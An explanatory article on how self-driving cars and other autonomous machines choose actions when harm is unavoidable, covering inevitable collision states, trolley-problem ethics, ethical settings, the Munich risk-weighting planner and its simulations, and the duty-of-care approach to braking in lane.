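# How autonomous vehicles and robots decide when harm cannot be avoided, and the case for formal ethical governors

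## What unavoidable harm means for a machine that moves

Autonomous machines, including self-driving cars, delivery drones, hospital robots and some weapons, choose their movements without a person directing each one. Occasionally such a machine reaches an unavoidable-harm situation, in which every action it can still take carries a substantial risk of injuring someone. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have disagreed for more than a decade about what it should then do. Some want it to spread the risk by an explicit formula. Others want it to brake and keep to the duty of care that the law already places on drivers. Some roboticists would add an ethical governor, a separate component that checks the machine's proposed actions against ethical rules and blocks or replaces those that fail. Their critics would keep ethical reasoning out of machines altogether.

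### How the machine acts

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. It repeats a loop many times a second. The sensing software uses data from cameras, radar and laser scanners to build a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. A prediction module estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner then proposes a path and a speed, and the controller turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. By then new data have arrived and the loop starts again, so the car carries out only the first moments of any plan.

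*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that predicts each road user's future position as a probability distribution, a bell curve around a best guess. At every step, the planner adds up the risk along a candidate path, adds a penalty for slow progress, and looks for the path with the lowest total. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. It can differ for two people in the same collision, since a cyclist who hits a car is hurt far more badly than the people inside it.

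An autonomous car drives differently depending on whose risk its planner counts. In one simulation by Tolksdorf and colleagues, a car turning left at a T-junction pulled out ahead of the traffic when it counted only the risk to itself, but stopped and let another vehicle pass when it also counted the risk to others. The weights in the planner moved some risk from one person to another even though there was no emergency.

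### When physics leaves no safe action

A robot is in an inevitable collision state, as *Inevitable collision states* defines it, when a collision will eventually occur whatever path the robot follows. The definition accounts for the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles, including moving ones. Speed matters most because braking distance rises with the square of speed, and *The region of inevitable collision* shows that the set of positions from which a collision is inevitable grows at the same quadratic rate.

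After a crash, an analyst can find the moment when it became unavoidable. The method in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) holds the recorded paths of the surrounding vehicles fixed and searches for any path the car could have driven, within the limits of tyre grip, without hitting them. If no such path exists, the collision was already unavoidable. The car cannot run this test on the road because it does not know what paths the surrounding vehicles will take.

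Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, argues that even a careful machine cannot always stay out of inevitable collision states on the road. A passenger car travelling at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer needs eight, and nobody can accurately predict the surrounding traffic that far ahead. The car also cannot treat every conceivable movement as a threat. A driver who speeds towards a stationary queue and moves into the turning lane at the last moment looks, until then, exactly like a driver about to cause a rear-end crash, and a car that took evasive action each time would itself be a hazard. Engineers can only lower the probability of entering an inevitable collision state. Hardware faults, software bugs, misread objects and road users hidden from the sensors all add to the remaining risk. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026)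 addresses the problem of hidden road users.

Steering can avoid some collisions that braking cannot. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 1,880 simulations of a T-junction emergency at different speeds, warning times and levels of road friction. The average impact speed was 9.0 km/h with emergency steering, compared with 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone. Emergency steering avoided the collision in 81% of cases, but nearly a fifth still ended in one.

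An inevitable collision is not quite the same as unavoidable harm. A car that is bound to hit an empty cardboard box is in an inevitable collision state, but nobody is in danger. An empty robotaxi may be able to avoid hurting anyone by steering into a roadside tree, which could injure a passenger if it were carrying one. A car may also face no certain collision and still have a serious chance of hurting someone on every available path.

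Most of the examples involve cars, but other machines can also be unable to avoid harm. A drone that loses power has to come down somewhere, and a fixed-wing aircraft flying low in steep terrain, the setting of *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024), cannot stop in mid-air and wait for a better option. A care robot lifting a patient who starts to slip may cause an injury whether it tightens its grip or lets go. Factory and service robots can usually stop, though perhaps not in time, and even a slow one can break a bone. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* puts an adult's chance of a fractured shin at 7.7% when a service robot hits at 1 m/s, a slow walk, and at 33.2% at 3.1 m/s. Autonomous weapons differ from the other machines because they are meant to cause harm, and the difficulty is to avoid hitting people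 near the target.

### A running case

Suppose a car with one passenger is travelling at 80 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead. The brakes act after 0.2 seconds and slow the car at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

- 80 km/h is 22.2 m/s, so the car covers 22.2 × 0.2 = 4.4 m before it starts to slow. That leaves 20.6 m.
- Its speed on reaching the pedestrian is √(22.2² − 2 × 8 × 20.6) ≈ 12.8 m/s, or about 46 km/h.
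- At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) the same car would have needed 3.3 m for the delay and 16.7² ÷ (2 × 8) = 17.4 m for the braking. It would have stopped in about 21 m, with 4 m to spare.

The car faces no dilemma below about 66 km/h. Harm is therefore unavoidable only during the last second and a half, and whoever set the car's speed on that stretch of road could have prevented it by choosing a lower speed.

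At 80 km/h the car could swerve instead of braking. If it used all its tyres' grip for steering, it could move roughly 3.4 m sideways, about the width of a lane, before drawing level with the pedestrian. But tyres have limited grip to share between steering and braking, so a car that swerves hard reaches whatever is to the side at a much higher speed than if it had braked in a straight line. Here an oncoming cyclist is on the left and a tree is on the right. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

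| Option | Person at risk | Chance of collision | Chance of death if hit | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | Pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| B. Swerve left | Cyclist | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| C. Swerve right | Passenger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| | Pedestrian | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Option C puts two people at risk, with a total risk of 0.13. Option B has the lowest total risk, Option C has the lowest maximum risk to any one person, and Option A is the only one that puts neither the cyclist nor the passenger at risk.

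Real injury data would change the table. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 crashes and found a 10% risk of death at an impact speed of about 50 km/h and 25% at about 59 km/h. The table's 0.2 is therefore too high for an impact at 46 km/h. It belongs nearer to 56 km/h, where the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of the same research, *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), gives 19%. Replacing 0.2 with 0.1 for the pedestrian lowers option A to 0.09 and option C to 0.11, so braking now has the lowest total of the three. A planner might easily make an error of this size, and changing this one input is enough to reverse the order.

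Counting only deaths also leaves out serious injuries. In Monfort and Mueller's data, half of the pedestrians hit at 49 km/h would suffer serious or fatal injuries. The risk also depends on the height of the vehicle's front end. At 56 km/h, the chance of such injuries was 52% with a front end as high as the median car's and 91% with one as high as the median pickup's. Two vehicles with identical software but different front ends should therefore have different entries in the table.

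### The trolley problem and two kinds of ethical theory

Most discussions of such cases start from a thought experiment in Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and whoever is on the chosen track will die. Almost everybody thinks the driver should steer towards the one. Foot wanted to know why the same people would be appalled at a judge who framed an innocent man to stop a riot that would kill five. Her answer was that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them. The driver will injure someone either way and should do the least injury possible, whereas the judge would injure one person in order to help others.

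Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged this answer by giving the choice to a bystander next to the switch. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody, so by Foot's reasoning the bystander should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought the bystander may still throw it, even though a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. She used "the trolley problem" to name the question of why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not.

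A self-driving car resembles Foot's driver more than Thomson's bystander, because the car itself will hit someone. A care robot that sees someone about to fall is closer to the bystander. Foot's paper also includes an early version of the drone case, in which the pilot of an aircraft about to crash must decide whether to steer from a more to a less inhabited area.

Two families of ethical theory lead to different answers in these stories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines its subject as the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. The classic form, utilitarianism, adds up the good and the bad for everyone, gives each person equal weight, and requires the act with the best total. Versions differ on whether actual or expected consequences count, though a planner can use only expected ones. The method suits a computer, but Goodall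 notes an awkward result: a car that minimised the cost of the damage would choose to hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, because the helmeted rider is less likely to suffer an expensive brain injury.

Duty-based, or deontological, ethics holds that some choices are wrong however good their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a disagreement among its defenders over whether it is wrong to intend a harm, to cause it, or only to do both together. Some permit redirecting an existing threat from many people to a few, which lets the tram driver turn. It is unclear whether this would cover the swerve to the left in option B, which could be seen as redirecting an existing danger or as creating a new one for a cyclist who was safe. Duties are also hard to write as code. In Goodall's example, a car that literally follows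 a rule never to harm a human might not brake before a crash, because braking would give its passengers whiplash.

Neither family began with odds like those in the table. The tram story involves one decision, and the outcome of each alternative is known, which is why Goodall considers it simpler than ordinary driving. Foot acknowledged that in real life the lone workman's death would rarely be certain, since he might hold on to the tunnel wall while the tram passed.

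### Designed to be safe, or reasoning about ethics

A machine can behave acceptably in an emergency without anything resembling ethical thought. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2007) distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. For example, a cash machine gives out the right amount of money, and an aircraft warns its pilots when the ground is close. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a resolution when principles conflict. The other two kinds are the ethical impact agent, which is anything whose actions have good or bad effects, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and the full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, which has consciousness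 and free will.

The roboticist Alan Winfield applied the scheme to real machines in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). He classed a robot that halts when a person walks in front of it as an implicit agent, and his own laboratory robot as an explicit one, because it simulates the result of each possible next action and uses safety rules to choose between them. He still called his robot an "ethical zombie", conceding that it has no choice about following those rules and cannot justify a decision afterwards.

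Anyone would classify a car that always brakes in its lane as an implicit agent. A car that fills in the table above and chooses the row with the smallest total is harder to classify. It would probably pass Winfield's test, since it models consequences and compares them. Moor also requires an explicit agent to resolve conflicts between principles, and a program that minimises a sum has none to resolve, because its designer did that when choosing what to add up. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

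The distinction matters to anyone who must show that the machine is fit for use. One tool is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property. An engineer might prove that the software commands full braking whenever it detects a pedestrian within stopping distance. The proof covers every case the model allows, while a road test covers only the cases that occur during the test. However, someone must first state the property exactly, and the proof doesn't show that the car will detect the pedestrian. The other tool is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can include proofs, test results, crash records and the designers' assumptions. For the car in the running example, those assumptions would include the 0.2-second delay, the grip of the tyres, and the decision to drive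 at 80 km/h on a road where pedestrians can step out 25 m ahead.

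## The case for deciding in advance who bears the risk

People who want an explicit rule for unavoidable harm start from the difference in how long drivers and programmers have to decide. A driver who sees a pedestrian step out has about a second to respond, and her response is closer to a reflex than a decision, whereas the people who write a car's software have months. In 2014 Goodall based a second paper, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, on this difference. He argued that some of what automated vehicles do just before a crash will have a moral component, but that there is no obvious way to encode human morals in software.

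In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Lin argued that when a decision is made affects how we judge it. We readily forgive a driver who swerves in panic and kills someone, but a programmer who writes the instruction for the same swerve months earlier has no such excuse, and the result looks premeditated. Lin was just as uneasy about the rules that first come to mind, such as hitting the sturdier of two vehicles because the people inside are likelier to survive. A car following that rule is running something like a targeting algorithm, and people who bought a sturdy car for their own safety would be more likely to be hit.

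On this view, a planner with no ethical rules still distributes risk, because any path it produces will pass closer to some people than to others. This happens in ordinary driving too. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving towards the cyclist adds to the cyclist's risk, and moving towards the truck adds to the passengers'. Any position the software chooses in the lane divides the risk between them, whether or not anyone intended it to.

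Someone has to choose a policy in advance, but it doesn't follow that the policy must weigh one person's risk against another's. A rule to brake in the lane and never swerve is also fixed in advance, and it involves no such comparison. Ethical settings, Ethical Valence Theory and risk-distributing planners all go further and weigh risks between people.

### Ethical settings

Jason Millar, an engineer and philosopher, asked who should make the choice. In his 2014 tunnel problem, a car with one passenger is about to enter a narrow mountain tunnel when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger. Millar compared the passenger to a patient facing an end-of-life treatment decision. A doctor may know more than the patient but still needs the patient's consent. Millar thought an engineer who decides how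 the car will respond without asking the passenger is paternalistic in the same way as a doctor who ignores the need for consent. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a patient who refuses treatment risks only his own life, while the passenger's choice may kill a child whom nobody consulted.

An ethical setting is a rule, or a position on a dial, that someone stores in the car before the trip. Some settings would encode an ethical theory, and the simplest utilitarian one would choose the action with the lowest total risk. Derek Leben proposed an alternative in 2017, based on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that the rules of a just society should favour its worst-off members. Leben's program estimates each person's chance of survival under each available action, then chooses the action that makes the lowest chance as high as possible.

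In the running case, the utilitarian setting selects option B, the swerve towards the cyclist, while Leben's selects option C, the swerve towards the tree. The person most at risk in option C is the passenger, who has a 91% chance of surviving, compared with 88% for the cyclist in option B and 82% for the pedestrian in option A.

Other settings would encode the user's preference. The legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor suggested an "ethical knob" in 2017 that runs from full altruism to full egoism, with equal treatment in the middle. The knob sets the weight *w* of the passenger's risk relative to everyone else's. In the running case, option C then has a weighted risk of 0.09*w* + 0.04, while option B has a weighted risk of 0.12 whatever *w* is. The car heads for the tree if *w* is below 0.89 and for the cyclist if it is above, so under equal treatment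 (*w* = 1) it heads for the cyclist. At the egoist end, where only the passenger's risk counts, options A and B both have a weighted risk of zero, and the setting gives no basis for choosing between them.

Lin thought adjustable settings were a terrible idea, because the maker would still have designed the option to endanger cyclists, and a customer who chose it would have planned the harm. In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller objected for a different reason. If everyone can choose, each person does better with the selfish setting whatever the others do, but everyone ends up less safe than if all cars minimised total harm. They concluded that one setting should be compulsory. Their argument holds only if the compulsory setting lowers everyone's own risk, which is doubtful for someone who travels everywhere in a heavy car and never walks.

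### Ethical Valence Theory

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) presents Ethical Valence Theory, in which every road user has a claim on how the car behaves. The worse the injury a person would suffer, the stronger their claim. Each road user also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that person first. A moral profile determines how the car weighs its passengers' claims against those of people outside.

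The theory compares individual people's claims without adding them up, so many small risks can't outweigh one grave risk. The number of people still matters in the ranking, where the vehicle or group with more high-ranked members takes precedence. The car uses the theory only when every available action would endanger its passengers or someone else, or break a traffic rule, and an ordinary planner drives the rest of the time.

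Evans and colleagues work through two profiles:

- **Risk-averse altruism** protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the car's passengers is not severe.
- **Threshold egoism** protects the passengers, as long as the risk to someone with a higher valence is not severe.

Whether a collision is "severe" depends on the change of speed in the impact. The limit is 7.78 m/s for a frontal crash between vehicles, where the chance of a serious injury is about 10%, and 6.94 m/s for a collision with a pedestrian.

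In their example, a car can hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's own passengers the lowest. At 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), the collisions with the pedestrian and the wall are both under the limit, so the altruistic car hits the wall to protect the pedestrian and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian to protect its passengers. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), every collision is over the limit, and both profiles stop protecting the people they normally favour. The altruistic car then saves its passengers by hitting the pedestrian, and the egoistic car saves the pedestrian by hitting the wall.

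A buyer could hardly guess from the label that the altruistic car is the one that hits the child in the faster crash. A defender could say that a threshold should work this way, since few people would buy a car programmed to kill them if necessary. Near the threshold, though, a small error in the estimated speed would change who gets hit, and Evans and colleagues concede that harm estimates will remain approximate. They also concede that ranking people by age conflicts with the German ethics commission's ban on distinctions by personal features, and suggest that ranking them by physical vulnerability might comply.

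In the running case, the altruistic profile would rule out option C, because a car that swerves hard would hit the tree at well over 28 km/h. The car would then choose between options A and B according to whether the pedestrian or the cyclist ranks higher. If vulnerability is the only criterion, the two rank about the same, and the car has to use its estimate of the harm instead.

### Distributing risk by formula

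A group at the Technical University of Munich gave up on starting from a single ethical theory. Franziska Poszler, one of its members, told *European Scientist* that this approach had reached a dead end, because in many traffic situations every option violates some ethical principle. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) instead calculates the risk that each possible path poses to each person, and combines several ethical principles into one score for each path. It works the same way in ordinary traffic and in emergencies.

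Ten times a second, the planner samples many possible paths for the next two seconds and estimates every road user's risk on each of them. It then sorts the paths into four levels defined by Geisslinger and colleagues: physically impossible, leading to a collision, exceeding a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. The car follows the path with the lowest cost-function value in the best level that contains any paths.

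Risk is again probability times harm, *pH*, with *H* running from 0 to 1. Because the chances of hitting the same person at successive instants are not independent, the planner uses the highest value of *pH* along the path. Harm depends mainly on how much the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, with masses *m*, speeds *v* and an angle *α* between their directions, the change is

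Δ*v*_A = *m*_B ÷ (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos *α*)

If the car in the running case weighs 1,500 kg and hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 12.8 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 12.2 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s. Two curves fitted to US crash records, one for people in vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists, convert this change in speed (Δ*v*) into the probability of a serious injury. The model leaves out age, sex and damage to property.

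The planner then combines four terms into a single risk cost:

*J* = *w*_B*J*_B + *w*_E*J*_E + *w*_M*J*_M − *w*_B*J*_R

- **Total risk**, *J*_B, is the sum of everyone's risk divided by the number of road users, *n*. This is the utilitarian term.
- **Equality**, *J*_E, is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- **Worst-off person**, *J*_M, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1. Since *H* is never above 1, a larger *γ* makes the term smaller.
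- **Responsibility**, *J*_R, is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by a number *r*, which is 0 for someone who did nothing to cause the danger and always stays below 1. Subtracting this term makes the risk of a responsible person count for less.

A person's *r* depends on whether he broke a traffic rule, how much danger his vehicle brings to the road, and whether he had room to act differently. Geisslinger and colleagues include the term partly to deter pedestrians, who might otherwise learn that they can make self-driving cars stop by stepping in front of them. They say that the planner will never raise a responsible person's risk for its own sake. That is true only if *J*_R, like *J*_B, is divided by *n*, and the printed formula omits the division. Without it, with two road users and *r* = 0.6, a person's risk would enter the total with a weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so endangering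 him would lower the total that the planner minimizes.

The maximum acceptable risk is a limit separate from the sum, and the car may exceed it only when no valid path is left. The planner normally counts comfort and progress towards the destination as well as risk, but in that case it counts only risk.

The running case has three road users, and the chance of death if hit can stand in for harm. With *γ* = 1 and the responsibility term left out for now, the costs are:

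| Term | A. Brake in lane | B. Swerve left | C. Swerve right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.060 | **0.040** | 0.043 |
| Equality | 0.120 | 0.080 | **0.060** |
| Worst-off person | **0.200** | 0.600 | **0.200** |
| Average of the three | 0.127 | 0.240 | **0.101** |

Unlike Leben's rule, the worst-off term ignores probability. It ranks option B last because a cyclist who is hit will probably die, even though the car will probably miss him. It also ranks options A and C equally, although the car is much more likely to hit the pedestrian in A. With equal weights, the planner swerves towards the tree. The planner would choose option B only if the worst-off term had almost no weight and total risk had more than six times the weight of equality.

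The car's choice also depends on the pedestrian's responsibility. Suppose the pedestrian crossed against a red light and the car chooses by total risk alone, with the pedestrian's share multiplied by 1 − *r* to account for the offence. If *r* is below 0.25, the car swerves towards the cyclist. Between 0.25 and 0.36 it swerves towards the tree, and above 0.36 it brakes in its lane and hits the pedestrian. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of *r* for a given offence to future research, and accept that a sensor cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life.

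### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner, with equal weights, through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others built by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that had no risk term. Pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, and the car's own risk was similar with both.

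Geisslinger repeated the comparison in his dissertation with weights averaged from an online survey of 247 people: 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off person and 11.7% for equality. The table gives the total harm from all collisions in the 2,000 scenarios, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user.

| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
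|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off person only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The planner with no risk term gives some support to the claim that not specifying who bears the risk is also a choice. Nobody programmed it to disregard pedestrians and cyclists, yet they suffered five times as much harm as they did with the survey weights.

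The difference from the selfish planner was smaller. Total harm was only 0.33 lower, or about 2%, which is too little to mean much with so few collisions. The weights mostly redistributed harm. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell by 1.91, while harm to the car rose by 0.51. Geisslinger describes this as a shift from vulnerable road users to the car, but his figures imply that harm to people in other vehicles rose about twice as much as harm to the car, from 3.16 to 4.23.

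Two of the principles did badly when used alone. Minimising the worst possible harm led to almost as much harm as ignoring risk, probably because the planner is not penalised for making a collision more likely. Equality protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but total harm was 36% higher than when the planner minimised only total risk. The equality principle is met whenever everyone is in equal danger, however great that danger is.

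Adding the maximum acceptable risk to the planner with the survey weights reduced harm further. With a limit of one in 100,000, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, a drop nearly ten times the difference between the planner with the survey weights and the selfish planner. The split of harm between road users hardly changed. In one example, a car with no limit overtook a slow scooter on a road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the same car with a limit of one in ten million stayed behind the scooter. When the planner planned only one second ahead instead of two, it could not properly assess the danger of overtaking. A limit would also not necessarily have slowed the car in the running case, because the planner counts only road users it has already detected.

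These figures are useful for comparing planners but are a poor guide to how many people would get hurt on real roads. The scenarios are unusually hard, and the winning programs in a 2023 competition solved only 36% to 50% of those they were given. The other road users follow fixed tracks and will drive into the back of a car that slows down, which may be why a stricter limit of one in a million produced slightly more harm (12.73). For the same reason, neither study could test the responsibility term, which sends the car in the running case in three different directions. The Technical University of Munich announced it would test the software on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR.

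Geisslinger found that the paths a car planned under different principles usually differed only slightly, so an observer of a single scenario would barely notice which principle it was following. In a few scenarios, though, the paths were more than 10 m apart after two seconds. He suggests collecting those scenarios as a test of a car's ethics, which a regulator could run without seeing the code.

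### Risk from the other road user's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates all risks from the car's own point of view. The planner has the car's intended path, but a driver whose blind spot the car is passing through does not know where it is about to go. Their 2026 planner therefore calculates two risks for each encounter: the risk to the car, given how well it can predict the other road user, and the risk to that road user, given how well they can predict the car. An egoistic planner minimises the risk to the car, an altruistic planner minimises the risk to the other road user, and a collective planner minimises the average of the two.

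Tolksdorf and colleagues are right that the Munich planner leaves out the uneven uncertainty. They also say that it overlooks differences in how badly a collision hurts each side, but the formula for Δ*v* produces such differences.

In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective planner put 7.5% to 8.7% more risk on the car than the egoistic planner did, and 8.4% to 22.3% less on each of the other road users. The altruistic planner performed worst overall because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently protecting other people better. The collective planner also adjusted its driving to how well others could predict its movements. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict it well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they could not.

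The percentages refer to the planner's risk score, not to injuries. The researchers also had to set by hand how well other people could predict the car, because models that estimate this are still at an early stage. Even so, the idea applies to the running case, where an oncoming cyclist expects the car to stay in its lane and has little chance of reacting to a sudden swerve. A collective planner would therefore probably rate option B as more dangerous than it appears in the table.

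### Whether weights can settle a moral question

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the Munich group's use of ethical theory. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they objected that the planner uses some of its principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, which affect people's prospects over whole lives, but the Munich planner applies it to the worst injury that could happen in the next two seconds. In the running case, option B ranks first on total risk and last on the worst-off term. Adding the two terms produces an answer, but a utilitarian would say the second term should not be there, and a follower of Rawls has no reason to accept the relative weights the formula gives them.

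Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides of a similar dispute in medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress gave doctors a short list of principles to balance against one another. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser replied that, without an underlying theory, no one can use such a list to decide what to do when its principles conflict. Doctors can discuss a hard case with colleagues, but a planner has only a tenth of a second, so its weights must already determine how to resolve such conflicts.

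Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted in October 2023, comes closest to a reply. He writes that philosophers look for consistent theories while engineers try to improve on what exists, and he offers the planner as a first suggestion. Any single principle gives counterintuitive results in some scenario, and the European Commission's expert group had asked for several shared principles. He wants a social consensus to determine the weights, and his survey was a first attempt to find it.

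The survey had nine questions, each with two ways of distributing risk. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights fitted all their answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. So a weighted sum can represent how most of these people judged these cases. But participants could only trade the three principles against each other, so someone who thinks it is always wrong to swerve at a bystander could not say so. Participants also disagreed widely, with their weights for the worst-off term spread over about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger acknowledges that the sample was biased, since most participants were young men, and that an average of their views is a compromise and not a consensus.

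Weights chosen by engineers do not settle the moral question, and the Munich group doesn't claim that they do. Writing the weights down lets other people see them and object. But much of the moral content is in the choice of terms, the size of *r*, the maximum acceptable risk, and the decision to treat all serious injuries alike. Even equal weights are not neutral, because in the running case the worst-off term is several times larger than the other two and makes up two-thirds of option C's total and more than four-fifths of option B's.

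The critics Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, also see the technology as an opportunity to decide in advance what should happen in which accident. They want the public to make that decision, with moral theory as a check on it. Unlike the Munich formula, they distinguish between sacrificing someone to block a threat and turning the threat towards fewer people. In one of their cases, an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small car with one passenger into its path. The formula's term for total risk would favour doing this. Paulo and Kirchmair consider it impermissible, although they would allow a car to turn away from a larger group towards a smaller one.

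Hölzer (2025) reviews the book from an engineer's perspective in *Enter Technico* and doubts that this distinction can support a regulation. Philosophers have never agreed on why turning is permissible when sacrificing is not, and Thomson later gave up her view that the bystander may throw the switch. Hölzer would drop swerving as an option and make braking the default.

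## The case for relying on the duty of care and on avoiding collisions

A car that brakes by default, as Hölzer proposes, never has to compare its potential victims. Some engineers reach a similar answer from the law that already governs human drivers. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford University, describes developing this answer with collaborators at Ford. Ford has a policy of always following the law, and they began by asking whether that policy covers automated driving and when, if ever, a car may ethically break a traffic law.

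### What the car owes to each road user

Gerdes and his collaborators read the traffic code together with appeal court decisions and the instructions that judges give to juries. They published the result as *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022). As Gerdes tells it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Drivers owe every other road user a duty of care. They meet it by obeying the traffic laws, except where breaking one is necessary to avoid a collision. An automated car takes on the same duty.
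2. A car that keeps to this duty will crash only if someone else fails in theirs, or if something like a mechanical failure, a fallen tree or a sinkhole intervenes.
3. The car still owes a duty to a person who runs a red light or turns across its path, so it must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person.
4. It owes the same duty to everyone else, so it may not escape the collision by endangering someone who had no part in it.

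The car therefore tries to resolve the conflict with whoever caused it, regardless of who is more likely to be injured or how many people are on each side.

If the pedestrian in the running case had no right to cross, Gerdes's principles select option A, braking in the lane. They exclude option B because it would endanger a cyclist who was riding lawfully. Option C is harder to exclude, because steering toward the tree cuts the chance of hitting the pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.2, and the car is supposed to use all its physical abilities to avoid that collision. The principles exclude option C only if the passenger also counts as a bystander. Gerdes does say the car has obligations to its passengers, and he finds the idea of a car that sacrifices them unpalatable.

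He gives several reasons for protecting bystanders. People who follow the rules of the road expect to travel safely, and a car that swerved into them would break that understanding. A manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability. The car also can't know how other people will react or how a particular impact will turn out. The running case supports this last point, since a more realistic injury figure for the pedestrian changes the option with the lowest total risk from B to A.

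Uncertainty is a weaker argument when one path is clearly safer. If the chance of hitting the cyclist in option B were one in a thousand instead of one in five, the cyclist's risk of death would be 0.0006, or 1/300 of the pedestrian's in option A. Most people would want the car to swerve. Gerdes himself lets a car cross a double yellow line to avoid a bicycle when there is no oncoming traffic, but a car's sensors can only show that oncoming traffic is unlikely. Someone must decide how small the risk to a bystander has to be before a swerve is acceptable. The duty of care doesn't set this limit, which would work much like the maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner.

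*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) imagines an automated system that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed, and argues that a system must meet limits on patterns of behaviour as well as on single manoeuvres. A fleet that always resolves conflicts at the expense of whoever caused them could concentrate the remaining harm on people who make mistakes on foot, including children.

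### Rules for avoiding collisions

Gerdes's earlier work did not include the principle about bystanders. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguished two ways of putting an ethical aim into a planner. A cost is a number that the planner weighs against other numbers, as in the Munich formula. A constraint is a limit that the planner may not cross as long as some path stays within it. They made avoiding collisions a constraint so that the planner could never accept an avoidable collision in exchange for a smoother ride. They based the constraint on collisions rather than injuries because a car can usually tell a pedestrian from a vehicle but has little basis for predicting how severe the injuries would be.

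Their rules imitate the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The car should above all avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists. It should avoid other vehicles unless that means hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and avoid other objects unless that means hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. A fourth rule, ranked below these, could require the car to obey traffic law.

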